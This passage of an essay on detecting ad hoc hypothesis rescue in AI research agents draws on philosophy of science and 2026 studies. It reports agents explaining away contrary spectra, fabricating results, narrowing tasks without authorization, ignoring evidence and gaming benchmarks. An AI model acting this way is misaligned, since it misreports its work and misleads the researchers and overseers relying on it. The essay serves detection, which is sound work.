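# Detecting ad hoc hypothesis rescue in automated AI research agents

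## Ad hoc rescue, AI research agents and the records they leave

An ad hoc rescue defends a hypothesis against contrary evidence by adding an excuse that accounts for the evidence but has no other support. Philosophers of science have argued about such excuses since the early twentieth century. The issue now also arises with AI systems that run experiments, read the results and write up conclusions, often with nobody watching each step. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of a log in which one such system carries out a rescue.

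The system, built on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to work out the structure of an unknown compound from its spectra. It proposed the isopropyl ester of 2-(dimethylamino)benzoic acid and used a tool to simulate that molecule's proton NMR spectrum. In proton NMR, each group of equivalent hydrogen atoms produces a signal whose size gives the number of hydrogens in the group. The simulated spectrum had a signal for six hydrogens at 1.46 parts per million, from the two methyl groups of the isopropyl unit. The measured spectrum had a signal for three hydrogens there, at 1.43. "So this isn't isopropyl ester," the system wrote. Its one remaining tool call computed a molecular formula. It then wrote that simulations are approximations and can have errors, and submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer.

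A simulator could easily misplace a peak by a few hundredths of a part per million, but it is much harder to see how it could double a count of hydrogens. An isopropyl group has six methyl hydrogens by definition, so counting them takes no simulation. A four-line signal at 5.05 parts per million, which the system listed as supporting evidence, also counts against the ester. A hydrogen next to three equivalent hydrogens normally gives four lines, while the central hydrogen of an isopropyl group has six equivalent neighbours and gives seven. After the contradiction, the system ran no test that could have shown whether the simulator was wrong, such as simulating a compound with a known spectrum.

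### The parts of a rescue

A *research agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to propose hypotheses, run experiments and report conclusions. The *base model* is the language model itself, and the *scaffold* is the software around it that supplies prompts, tools and memory. The scaffold formats the prompt, passes on each tool call, appends the result to the conversation and repeats until the agent stops.

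The *execution record* is the step-by-step log of what an agent wrote, what it ran and what came back. It is also called a transcript, trace or trajectory. How much it reveals depends partly on the scaffold. Ríos-García and colleagues used one scaffold, ReAct, in which the model writes out its reasoning alongside its tool calls, and another that handles tool calls in a structured form. They analysed reasoning only in the ReAct records because those include explicit reasoning steps. Under the other scaffold, the chemistry log might have contained a simulated spectrum and a final answer but not the excuse between them.

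Even when an agent writes down an excuse, that excuse may not be what produced its answer. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* cites the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who compares a model's reasoning text to the noises of effort someone might make over the phone to a fitness trainer without doing a single crunch. A definition of rescue that a reader can apply to a log therefore has to be based on what the agent wrote, ran and submitted, not on its motives.

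The *core hypothesis* is the claim the agent is defending or testing, in this case that the compound is the isopropyl ester. An *auxiliary assumption* is any other assumption the agent needs to draw a prediction from the core hypothesis. The chemistry agent relied on at least three: that the simulator was accurate, that the measured spectrum came from the sample, and that it had read the list of peaks correctly. A *patch* is a change to the auxiliary assumptions, or to the scope of the claim, that comes after a contrary result and leaves the core hypothesis in place. An *ad hoc rescue* keeps a core hypothesis with a patch that has no support beyond the result it explains away.

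A patch is not wrong in itself, because an agent that never questioned its tools would reject a good hypothesis whenever a bug in its code produced contrary results.

### Why a failed prediction leaves a choice

Rescue is possible because of a point of logic that the French physicist Pierre Duhem set out in the early 1900s. Write H for the core hypothesis, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliary assumptions, and O for the predicted observation. The prediction has the form

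(H and A₁ and … and Aₙ) → O.

If O does not occur, the conjunction on the left is false. At least one of its members must then be false, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed," in Duhem's words. The chemistry agent had one core hypothesis and three auxiliary assumptions, which makes sixteen combinations of true and false. The missing hydrogens ruled out only the combination in which all four are true. In seven of the remaining fifteen, the compound is still the isopropyl ester.

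Some hypotheses can be refuted directly. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, gives the example of Kepler's first law, that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Enough observations of a planet that fit no such ellipse would refute it. Newton's laws, however, predict an orbit only when combined with other assumptions, such as that only gravity acts on the planets and that the Sun is far heavier than they are. Most hypotheses a research agent tests are like Newton's laws in this respect, because testing them relies on code, data sets and simulators, any of which can be wrong.

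Duhem thought that scientists settle the matter by "good sense". His example was the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot, who for years altered and added auxiliary assumptions to defend the theory that light consists of particles. Biot gave up the theory after Léon Foucault's experiment showed that light travels faster in air than in water, although logic did not compel him to. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later went further, arguing that one can keep any belief by making drastic enough changes to others. "Good sense" is not much help to someone reading an agent's record, because it only names the judgement that the reader is trying to spell out.

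### Neptune and Vulcan

The standard illustration involves two proposed planets, only one of which exists. By the 1840s Uranus was straying from the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. One option was to change the law of gravity. *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (2014) reports that Friedrich Bessel had suggested in the 1820s that gravity might act differently on different bodies, but that experiments went against the idea. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier instead gave up the auxiliary assumption that there were only seven planets, and calculated where an eighth would have to be. Johann Galle observed Neptune in September 1846. Gillies puts it 52 arcminutes from the predicted position, a little under one degree.

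Le Verrier then met a similar problem with Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun was moving round too fast, by 33 to 38 arcseconds per century in his 1859 analysis, as *Search for a Solution of the Pioneer Anomaly* (2007) reports. He again proposed a new planet, Vulcan, this time inside Mercury's orbit. Some astronomers reported seeing it. Le Verrier admitted that the reported object was too light to cause the effect, yet *Theoretical terms of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artifacts* (2017) describes him as remaining a firm believer. Vulcan failed to appear when predicted, and nobody ever found it. In 1898 Simon Newcomb put the excess at 41.24 ± 2.09 arcseconds per century. Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's in 1915, gave 42.89, so the fault this time lay in the core theory.

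The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* treats the two episodes as one strategy with opposite results. In 1859 nobody could have told them apart by form, and Vulcan was arguably better supported, since the method had just succeeded. Astronomers could also work out from either patch where to point a telescope. Both patches were therefore independently testable, meaning that each implied something, other than the anomaly it was made to explain, that could turn out false. Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos based their criteria for ad hoc changes on that property.

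So Vulcan's non-existence does not make the 1859 proposal an ad hoc rescue. The label better fits the later defence of the planet, when searches had found nothing and believers needed further excuses to keep it. Someone judging an agent in the middle of a run, like an astronomer in 1859, cannot use the eventual outcome, but can see whether a patch gives anyone something to check. The chemistry agent's patch, as the agent left it, gave no one anything to check.

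### Neighbouring faults, and the opposite one

Several other kinds of research misconduct or error sit close to rescue, and a check for one will often miss the others.

| Practice | What the agent does | What to look for in the execution record |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc rescue | Keeps a hypothesis by means of an unsupported patch | A contrary result, then a patch, then no test of the patch |
| Fabrication | Reports a result that no experiment produced | A reported figure with no matching output |
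| Score gaming, or reward hacking | Gets a score in a way the task forbids | Code that uses forbidden data or tampers with the scoring |
| P-hacking | Tries analyses until one is statistically significant | More analyses in the log than in the report |
| HARKing | Presents a hypothesis formed after the results as one formed before | A hypothesis that first appears after the result it "predicted" |

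The chemistry agent's log contains an ad hoc rescue and no sign of the other four. The contrary result was genuine, and the agent quoted it correctly and stated its excuse openly in the final answer. A program that compared reported numbers with tool outputs would have found nothing wrong.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found five cases in which helper agents invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five.

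P-hacking relies on running many tests and leaving out the unwanted results. Twenty independent tests of effects that do not exist, at the usual 5% threshold, have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of giving at least one significant result. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that this problem becomes more urgent as agents become more capable, because they can produce plausible analyses and selectively reinforce them at a higher rate. Ad hoc rescue differs from p-hacking because the rescuer has to explain an unwanted result away.

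The social psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". HARKing is misleading because it presents a hypothesis formed after the results as if it had come before them. An agent that forms a hypothesis from its data and says so has not misled anyone. HARKing can follow a rescue if the agent patches its claim and then reports the patched version as what it had expected all along.

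Agents can also make the opposite error and abandon a hypothesis on weak evidence. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. One question was how to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of model had shifted away from the data the model was built for. The agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called that step "a huge leap". The Duhem problem applies here too, because a null result counts against a hypothesis only together with the assumption that the experiment was large and sensitive enough to find the effect. A rescue detector that rewarded agents simply for abandoning hypotheses would encourage this error.

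In the same runs, when AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents kept the approach and added caveats. This is called *narrowing*, which is related to rescue but milder. It saves a claim by shrinking its scope or qualifying it until the contrary result no longer counts against it. Narrowing can be honest and correct, but it can also leave a claim that hardly anything could contradict. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, reports related behaviour from an audit of 64 trajectories, in which agents replaced the required work with fewer experiments or a narrower objective, without authorization.

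### What research agents do at the end of 2026

Agents can now take a project from start to finish. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports five consecutive runs in which a system chose its own question within a set area and produced a revised paper whose results others can recompute. Humans gave no research input, and AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near workshop level. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the original researchers rejected both papers.

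*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolates one part of research, designing and interpreting experiments. In its eight AI research tasks, the model under test describes each experiment in words and decides what to conclude from the result, while a second agent, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. The limit is 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The score, called the *compute multiplier*, is the computing time that a human expert baseline needs to reach a given result, divided by the time that the model needs. The baseline is the best attempt on each task from a pool of 24 recruited experts. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at roughly a thirtieth of the experts' cost per run. The multiplier for leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

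So the best agents choose experiments more efficiently than experts do, at least on tasks of this kind. They are weaker at judging how much a result shows. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the people with the strongest runs first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also rarely dropped an idea partway through, because it bundled several training runs into one experiment. In one variant of the setup, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep generating text while it waited for results, and it commonly wrote down numerical predictions and criteria for stopping an experiment before the results arrived. A later reader needs these records to notice whether the agent changed its criteria after seeing the results.

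The tasks make it easy for an agent to discover that an idea is wrong, because they provide a fast and reliable validation score. Such a score is rare in open research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring on four tasks, the multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

### Why a correct answer is not enough

TasteVal grades the final submission, as most benchmarks do. Its auditing found no reward hacking in the official submissions of the current leading models, so those scores are legitimate, but they don't show how the agents handled unfavorable results.

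Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, measured how often AI agents find a working treatment without identifying the cause. They built simulated organisms with twenty genes and one hidden fault. An agent could experiment on the organism before naming the fault and then proposing a treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty to health but named the right fault in 55% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also restored all 20 and named the right fault in 35%. This is possible because a treatment can compensate for the fault by acting on a gene downstream of it.

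In one run, the agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. All three results matched what the true fault would produce, not what a fault in G008 would produce. The agent ran another fourteen experiments and still wrongly named G008 as the cause, but it proposed a treatment that worked, so anyone grading the run by its treatment would have given it full marks. Gogleva and colleagues describe no excuse for the three contrary results, so this looks less like a rescue than like *evidence non-uptake*, which means obtaining a result and then not using it. Ríos-García and colleagues found evidence non-uptake in most of the records they annotated.

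Agents can also score well on a benchmark when the data don't support its answers. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers altered benchmark items so that the data no longer supported the official answer, and Claude agents still received 77% of the benchmark's credit. An agent can also weigh every result properly and still be wrong, as an astronomer who looked for Vulcan in 1859 was. A benchmark that scores only the answer gives that agent the same mark as an agent that made its answer up.

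## Deciding what makes a patch ad hoc

To judge how an agent handled contrary evidence, a reader needs to know whether a patch has any support beyond the result it explains away. Philosophers disagree about what counts as support, so a patch can meet one standard but not another. Some require only that a further test could refute the patch. Others require that it has passed such a test, or that it follows from theories people already have reason to accept.

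### Popper's rule

In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934, English translation 1959), Karl Popper called the observation statements that contradict a theory its *potential falsifiers*. The more of them a theory has, the more it forbids and the more falsifiable it is. Popper's rule was that scientists should add an auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the whole system more falsifiable.

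The patch in the chemistry log fails this rule. Before the patch, the hypothesis that the compound was the isopropyl ester, together with the assumption that the simulator was accurate, ruled out a three-hydrogen signal near 1.4 parts per million. The agent then wrote that simulations can have errors, and set no limit on their size or kind. After that, no mismatch between the simulated and measured spectra could count against the hypothesis. A more specific excuse, such as that the simulator doubles the methyl count of every isopropyl group, would have ruled out a correct simulated count for any known isopropyl compound, so one more simulation could have refuted it.

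Popper made an exception for single observations. If nobody can repeat a measurement, it is harmless to assume it was a mistake. This exception will seldom apply to agents, because they can usually rerun a simulation or a training job.

It is hard to say exactly what "more falsifiable" means. Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, sets out an argument that Adolf Grünbaum published in 1976. Write T for the core theory, A for the old auxiliary assumption and A′ for its replacement. On the natural definition, the patched system has more content if T and A′ imply everything that T and A did, plus something extra. But A′ contradicts A, so a consistent patched system cannot imply A and always loses some content. Even the Neptune patch lost some, because the old system implied that nobody would ever see an eighth planet. Popper also proposed measuring a theory's content as 1 minus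 its probability, but he held that every universal theory has probability zero, so they all have a content of exactly 1.

Worrall drops the comparison of totals and looks for a correct prediction that the old system did not make and that differs from the data used to build the patch. His example of a patch with no such prediction comes from Immanuel Velikovsky, who held that a comet passing close to the Earth had parted the Red Sea. Some ancient cultures kept good records but mentioned no such catastrophe. Velikovsky accounted for this by claiming that these cultures, and only these, had suffered collective amnesia. His patched theory correctly implies something new, that their records mention no catastrophe, but he had used that fact to build the patch.

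A reader of an agent's log therefore doesn't have to measure content. It is enough to check that the patch is independently testable.

### The three kinds of ad hoc change in Lakatos and Zahar

A testable patch can still be a poor one. Lakatos (1970), in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, judged each change as part of a *research programme*, which has a core that its supporters do not give up and a *positive heuristic*, a plan for building and improving the auxiliary assumptions around that core. He called a change ad hoc₁ if it has no new content, ad hoc₂ if it has new content but no test has confirmed any of it, and ad hoc₃ if some of its new content has been confirmed but the change doesn't follow from the positive heuristic. Elie Zahar used the same division in a 1973 study of Einstein and Lorentz.

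Quantum physics offers a current example of a change without new content. Measurements on pairs of entangled particles violate Bell's inequality, which physicists derive from three assumptions, so at least one of the three is false. Most physicists give up one of the two assumptions associated with locality. Supporters of *superdeterminism* instead give up the third and say that the detector settings are correlated with hidden properties of the particles. Kitajima (2025), in *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science*, reports that the physicists behind two such models acknowledge that the models yield no new predictions. By Lakatos's definition, these models are ad hoc₁ and will remain so unless someone derives a new prediction from them.

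Lakatos added the third kind because a patch can pass a test too easily. In a footnote, he quotes the psychologist Paul Meehl's observation that better experiments make it harder for a theory to pass in physics but easier in psychology. A physical theory usually predicts a number, so a more precise measurement leaves less room for agreement by luck. A psychological hypothesis often predicts only that two groups differ, and a large enough sample will show some difference between almost any two groups. Many claims that agents test have the same weakness. If a method does nothing and the agent checks only which number is bigger, the claim "The method helps more on larger models" still has about an even chance of being confirmed. A confirmed prediction should count for more if it specified the effect's size as well as its direction.

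To apply the third kind to an agent, a reader needs a statement of the agent's guiding ideas written before the contrary result, such as a research plan. Suppose the plan was based on the idea that the method works by reducing noise in the gradients. A patch about batch size follows from that idea, since batch size affects that noise, but a patch about the choice of programming library does not. Many plans have too little detail to settle the question, and in those cases a reader should leave this criterion out.

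### What makes a prediction novel

Worrall and Lakatos both require a prediction to be novel, but people have meant different things by "novel". The simplest meaning is temporal, where a prediction is novel if nobody knew the result when the scientist made it. Carrier explains in *On Novel Facts* (1988) why this is too strict. Newton would get no credit for deriving Kepler's laws, nor Einstein for the motion of Mercury, because astronomers knew both beforehand. Lakatos sometimes relaxed the requirement and counted a known fact as novel if a theory explained it in a new way. Zahar objected that almost every fact then becomes novel, since a new theory gives a new account of nearly everything it covers.

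Zahar proposed that a fact is novel for a hypothesis if it was not part of the problem the hypothesis was built to solve. John Worrall restated this as a rule that a fact used to construct a theory cannot also be used to support it. By this test, Mercury's motion can support general relativity because, according to Zahar, Einstein did not design the theory to explain it.

The reason for the ban is clearest where a theory contains a free choice. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, discusses a theory in psycholinguistics on which a word is harder to read the less probable it is under some language model. Let d(u | c) be the measured difficulty of word u after context c, and define a language model by

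q(u | c) = e^(−d(u | c)) / Z(c),

where Z(c) is the sum of e^(−d) over all possible next words. Taking logarithms gives

−log q(u | c) = d(u | c) + log Z(c).

The left-hand side is the word's *surprisal*, so difficulty matches surprisal up to a constant for each context, whatever the measurements were. Choosing the model this way always gives a perfect fit, so the fit is no evidence for the theory. In practice, researchers had mostly estimated their models from ordinary text, which made the theory testable, because better models of text should then have predicted reading times better. Cotterell cites studies in which better models improve the predictions only up to a point, after which the predictions get worse. An agent could remove this conflict by choosing whichever model best fits the reading times, but those reading times could then no longer support the theory.

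Alan Musgrave objected that, on Zahar's account, two scientists who reached the same theory by different routes could deserve different amounts of credit for it. Carrier adds that historians often cannot reconstruct the route. Scholars have traced Lavoisier's work on combustion to the weight that metals gain when heated, the release of gas from metal compounds, the disappearance of heated diamonds, and other problems. These histories differ on which facts Lavoisier had already used, and so on which facts could support his theory.

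Musgrave suggested comparing a theory with its best rival instead, and counting any fact that the rival cannot explain. Worrall replied that whichever side first attached an awkward fact to its theory would then get the credit. To prevent this, Carrier requires the same hypothesis to explain at least one further, independent fact that contradicts the rival or falls outside its range. A "fact" here means a lawlike relation between two measurable quantities. Torricelli's idea that air has weight explained one fact, that suction pumps cannot lift water more than about ten metres, and implied two more, that the height of a liquid column depends on the liquid's density and on the altitude. Repeating the altitude experiment on another mountain only establishes the last of these more firmly. In the same way, an agent that reruns an experiment with five random seeds has only tested a single prediction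 more carefully.

An execution log can settle the temporal version for experiments that the agent ran itself, because it shows whether the prediction or the result came first. It can also settle much of the version that Zahar and Worrall defended. A complete log, which historians don't have for Lavoisier, contains everything the scaffold passed to the base model, so a result that arrived only after the agent wrote its patch cannot have shaped the patch.

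A run's log can't show whether the base model saw a published result in training. It also usually can't show whether the agent relied on a result already in its context, unless some code fitted a parameter to that result. The safest rule is to treat every published result, and every result the agent had already seen, as if the agent had used it to build the patch. This is stricter than Zahar's own test and would have denied Einstein credit for explaining Mercury's orbit. But unlike Einstein, an agent can often get a fresh result by running one more experiment.

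### Support from theory

A hypothesis can be independently testable without anyone having tested it. According to Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses* (2018), Grünbaum concluded in 1976 that an ad hoc hypothesis can have independent consequences, but that when the hypothesis is judged, these either have no support yet or have already turned out false. Whether a patch counts as ad hoc therefore depends on when it is judged, and it can lose the label later. Carrier distinguishes a further case, where consequences exist but nobody knows of them. This case will be common in agents' logs. A chemist might see at once how to test a patch that the agent didn't follow up, but the agent deserves no credit for the patch being testable.

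Jarrett Leplin argued in 1975 that no single feature makes a hypothesis ad hoc, and that several conditions have to hold together. Schindler counts a dozen, which fall under five headings:

- *Experimental anomaly*: a result contradicts the theory without the hypothesis and agrees with it once scientists add the hypothesis.
- *Justification*: that result is the only evidence for the hypothesis, and no other viable theory gives a reason to propose it.
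- *Tentativeness*: nobody yet has sufficient grounds to call the hypothesis true or false.
- *Consistency*: the hypothesis is compatible with the theory and with other accepted views.
- *Non-fundamentality*: the theory faces other problems that seem to be connected with the anomaly, and the hypothesis leaves them unsolved.

The last condition fits the chemistry log well. The missing hydrogens and the four-line signal point to the same answer, a carbon atom carrying one methyl group, not two. Blaming the simulator hides that connection. Schindler objects that if non-fundamentality is a necessary condition, no patch could count as ad hoc when the theory faces only one anomaly. The objection is sound, so connected problems should count as evidence of a rescue but should not be required.

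Schindler rejects both independent testability and independent support as ways to define ad hocness. Physicists complained that the mechanism that gives particles their mass in the standard model had too many arbitrary features, and the discovery of the Higgs boson did not resolve those complaints. In Schindler's view, the mechanism therefore remained ad hoc even after it gained independent support. Conversely, he finds no evidence that astronomers considered the Neptune hypothesis ad hoc, even before anyone had seen the planet. He instead calls a hypothesis introduced to save a theory ad hoc if neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe it *rather than its negation*.

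The italicised words matter because agents can produce a plausible general reason for almost anything. "Simulations are approximations" is true and agrees with everything chemists know. It gives a reason to expect slightly misplaced peaks, but not the wrong number of hydrogens. *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* (2022) similarly calls a solution ad hoc if no explanation backs it or if it does not diagnose the problem. The chemistry agent never named the fault that supposedly doubled the count.

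Schindler's definition has a loophole. He says that Newton's theory gave good reason to believe in another planet, given the irregular orbit of Uranus. One could equally argue that the ester hypothesis gave good reason to believe in a faulty simulator, given the spectrum. If we assume that the core hypothesis is true, any contrary result implies that some auxiliary assumption is false. Newton's theory did more, because together with the orbit it gave the planet's approximate position. The reason for a patch therefore has to go beyond the assumption that the core is right. It should either specify the fault closely enough for someone to check it or come from a source that does not depend on the core.

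The working definition of ad hoc rescue is best read as accepting support from either a test or theory, so that a patch is ad hoc only if it has neither. Schindler would object that the Higgs mechanism then doesn't count as ad hoc. But the physicists' complaint was about the quality of a theory, and an agent whose patch has passed a test is no longer explaining evidence away. In *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within*, Votsis proposes a numerical measure of ad hocness, partly so that machines can one day take over scientific work. Votsis concedes that the measure is impractical as it stands and outlines a more usable version.

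### When a claim shrinks

The criteria so far apply most naturally to a change in an auxiliary assumption. Narrowing instead changes the scope of the claim. The best account of narrowing is Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue first published in 1963–64, in which a class discusses Euler's formula for solids with flat faces: the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, equals 2. A cube fits the formula (8 − 12 + 6 = 2), but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

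Some of the students respond by *monster-barring*, redefining "polyhedron" to exclude the hollow cube so that the formula still holds. Others prefer *exception-barring*. They accept the counterexample and restrict the formula to solids that seem safe, such as convex ones. The teacher favours *lemma-incorporation*, going back to the proof to find the step that the counterexample breaks. The proof removes one face and stretches the remaining surface flat, which fails for the hollow cube because its inner and outer surfaces are not connected. The class then makes this step a condition of the theorem, so that it covers every polyhedron that can be flattened in this way.

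An agent can respond in any of these ways when an experimental claim runs into counterexamples. Suppose it claims that a new training method beats the standard one, and the method wins on five data sets but loses on three. The agent could say that the three are not proper benchmarks, which is monster-barring. It could notice that the three are small and claim that the method works except on small data sets, which is exception-barring. Or it could ask why the method should work, find that the derivation assumes classes of equal size, and confirm that the classes in the three data sets are unequal. Only the last response explains the failures. It also predicts that the method should win on those data sets once their classes are evened out, which the agent can test.

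An agent can easily find a property that separates the failures from the successes by chance. If there are fifty recorded properties, and a fair coin toss decides independently whether each of the eight data sets has each property, then any one property has a 1 in 128 chance of separating the wins from the losses exactly. The chance that at least one does is about 32%. An agent that can look up hundreds of properties will nearly always find such an "explanation".

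Exception-barring can still be honest. "It won on five of eight data sets, and the three losses were the small ones" is a correct report. It becomes a rescue when the agent treats the size boundary as a finding and counts the five wins as support for the narrower claim, because the agent used those wins to help draw the boundary. Monster-barring is more suspect because the wording of the claim can stay the same while its meaning changes. Popper banned unannounced changes of usage for this reason. He allowed scientists to change a definition if they then re-examined the system as if it were new.

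The wording of an exception also affects how testable a claim is. Schindler discusses the claim that all bread nourishes except bread from one region of France, and doubts that it is less testable than the original. If the exception means that bread from that region does *not* nourish, the claim still makes a prediction about every loaf. But the claim rules out less than before if the exception leaves open whether that bread nourishes.

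An agent that narrows a claim is reporting honestly if it states the original claim and the result that went against it, and describes the new boundary well enough for a reader to place a new case before seeing the outcome. It is rescuing the claim if it keeps the original headline, or if the only way to find the boundary is to see where the method failed. The same test applies to Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which answered criticism by adding caveats. A reader can tell from "We tested only small models" where the evidence stops, but "Results may vary in other settings" could be used to excuse any failure.

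### Two hard cases

#### The Lorentz–FitzGerald contraction

Physicists in the late nineteenth century thought that light travelled through a medium called the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through it. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along two perpendicular arms and back, and compared the arrival times. If each arm has length L, the Earth moves at speed v and light moves through the ether at speed c, the round trips should take

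(2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²) along the direction of motion, and

(2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²) across it.

The times should therefore have differed slightly, and turning the apparatus should have changed which arm was slower. The experiment showed no such effect. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz independently suggested that objects shrink along their direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²). Replacing L in the first expression with L√(1 − v²/c²) makes the two times equal. The Earth, at its orbital speed, would be about six centimetres shorter in that direction.

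Einstein called hypotheses of this kind contrived and ad hoc. Popper used the contraction as his example of an auxiliary hypothesis with no falsifiable consequences, until Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that it has one. If the arms have different lengths L₁ and L₂, the contraction makes the difference between the times

2(L₁ − L₂) / (c√(1 − v²/c²)).

This still depends on v, so the difference should change as the Earth's rotation and orbit change its speed through the ether. In 1932 Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike published an experiment with unequal arms and saw no such change. The contraction alone cannot explain that result, but special relativity can, because it also says that moving clocks slow down by the same factor, which cancels the effect.

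In a later footnote, Popper admitted the mistake but said the contraction hypothesis was still less testable than special relativity, which he took to show that ad hocness comes in degrees. On Grünbaum's account, the hypothesis was ad hoc in the 1890s because nothing yet supported its independent consequence, and after 1932 because that consequence had been shown to be false, at least for the version that posited only the contraction.

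Schindler's criterion gives a different reason, which is closer to what worried people at the time. Lorentz gave a plausibility argument for the contraction, not a derivation. The argument assumed that the forces holding matter together change with motion as electric forces do, though he admitted in 1895 that "there is no reason" to assume this. Schindler reports that Lorentz nevertheless told Einstein in 1915 that the hypothesis would have seemed less ad hoc if he had stressed this argument more. Janssen, in *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution* (2002), shows that Lorentz's later theory relied on a generalised form of the same assumption, that the laws for matter share a symmetry with the laws for electromagnetic fields. The theory gave no reason why they should. Lorentz's patch was testable in principle and had some theoretical motivation, but no test had supported it and the motivation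 was weak.

#### Pauli's neutrino

The neutrino raises the opposite problem. In beta decay a nucleus emits an electron. If it emitted nothing else, electrons from the same kind of decay should all have the same energy, but experiments found a continuous range. Niels Bohr was prepared to give up the conservation of energy in individual decays. In December 1930 Wolfgang Pauli kept it and proposed what he called a desperate remedy, an unseen particle, light and neutral, that carried off the missing energy. In 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated that such a particle would pass through matter so easily that there was no practical way of observing it. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it in 1956, using the enormous number of neutrinos from a nuclear reactor.

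The patch had consequences that could be tested without detecting the particle, though a reader in 1930 who required detection would have called it untestable. If the electron and the neutrino share a fixed amount of energy, the electrons' energies must stop sharply at that amount, and measurements in the early 1930s showed a sharp limit. Pauli's particle was also needed to balance spin. The electron carries off half a unit of spin while the nucleus's spin changes by whole units, so a second particle must carry half a unit too, as Pauli's did. This reason is independent of the argument about energy, so the neutrino passes Schindler's test without the loophole.

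The two cases suggest that a reader should record a patch's status before deciding whether to call it ad hoc. The patch may have no stated consequence, a stated consequence that nobody has tested, or one that has failed or passed a test. Pauli's patch went untested for its first years because the experiments were hard, while the chemistry agent left its patch untested although a test would have taken only one more tool call. An agent that lacks the resources to run a test can still say that its conclusion depends on an untested assumption, and it has much less excuse for submitting an answer after skipping an easy test.

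### Whether motive should count

In ordinary use, calling an excuse "ad hoc" means that someone made it up to save a theory. One reason to consider that purpose is Peter Lipton's argument that a scientist who is trying to accommodate a known result has a motive to force the theory to fit, which gives others reason to suspect that it is fudged. Another is that a developer who wants to train an agent out of rescuing its hypotheses would want to know why it does so.

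Even so, a detector should leave motive out of its verdict. Adams and Le Verrier meant to save Newton's theory, and nearly every useful patch starts from a similar aim, so the aim does not distinguish good patches from bad ones. As Schindler notes, it explains why people use ad hoc hypotheses, not what is wrong with them. An agent's motive is also hard to establish, because the reasoning text in a log may not be what produced the answer. Lipton's suspicion can still help a reader decide where to look, since a patch that appears straight after a contrary result deserves closer examination. A reader can also check the log for what the agent had seen when it wrote the patch, without inferring why it wrote it.

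In the table, "record" means the reader can find the answer in a complete execution record, and "world" means the reader needs subject knowledge or further experiments.

| Criterion | Question to put to the patch | Information needed | Where it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability (Popper) | Does the patched claim forbid something that the old one allowed? | Exact wording of the claim before and after | Record, if the wording is definite |
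| Independent testability (Popper) | Does the patch imply another result that could turn out false? | The consequences of the patch | Record for those the agent stated; world for those it missed |
| Confirmed new content (Lakatos, Zahar) | Has any such result come out as the patch implies? | The outcome of a test | Record, if the agent ran the test; otherwise world |
| Fit with guiding ideas (Lakatos, Zahar) | Does the patch follow from the plan that the agent already had? | A plan from before the contrary result | Record, if there is a plan |
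| Temporal novelty | Did the prediction come before anyone knew the result? | The order of prediction and result | Record for the agent's own experiments; world for published results |
| Novelty of use (Zahar, Worrall) | Did the agent build the patch without this result? | Everything the agent had seen by then | Record for the run; not for what the base model learned in training |
| Second independent fact (Carrier) | Does the patch explain another regularity that the rival cannot? | A rival hypothesis and its predictions | Record and world |
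| Support at the time (Grünbaum) | Does any evidence so far support an independent consequence? | The evidence available on that date | Record and world |
| Joint conditions (Leplin) | Do all the conditions hold, including connected problems left unsolved? | Other anomalies and accepted theory | Mostly world |
| Coherence (Schindler) | Is there a theoretical reason to believe the patch rather than its negation? | The core theory and background knowledge | World |
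| Purpose (ordinary usage) | Did the agent make the patch only to save the hypothesis? | The agent's reason for writing it | Motive |

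## Requiring predictions before results and testing each patch

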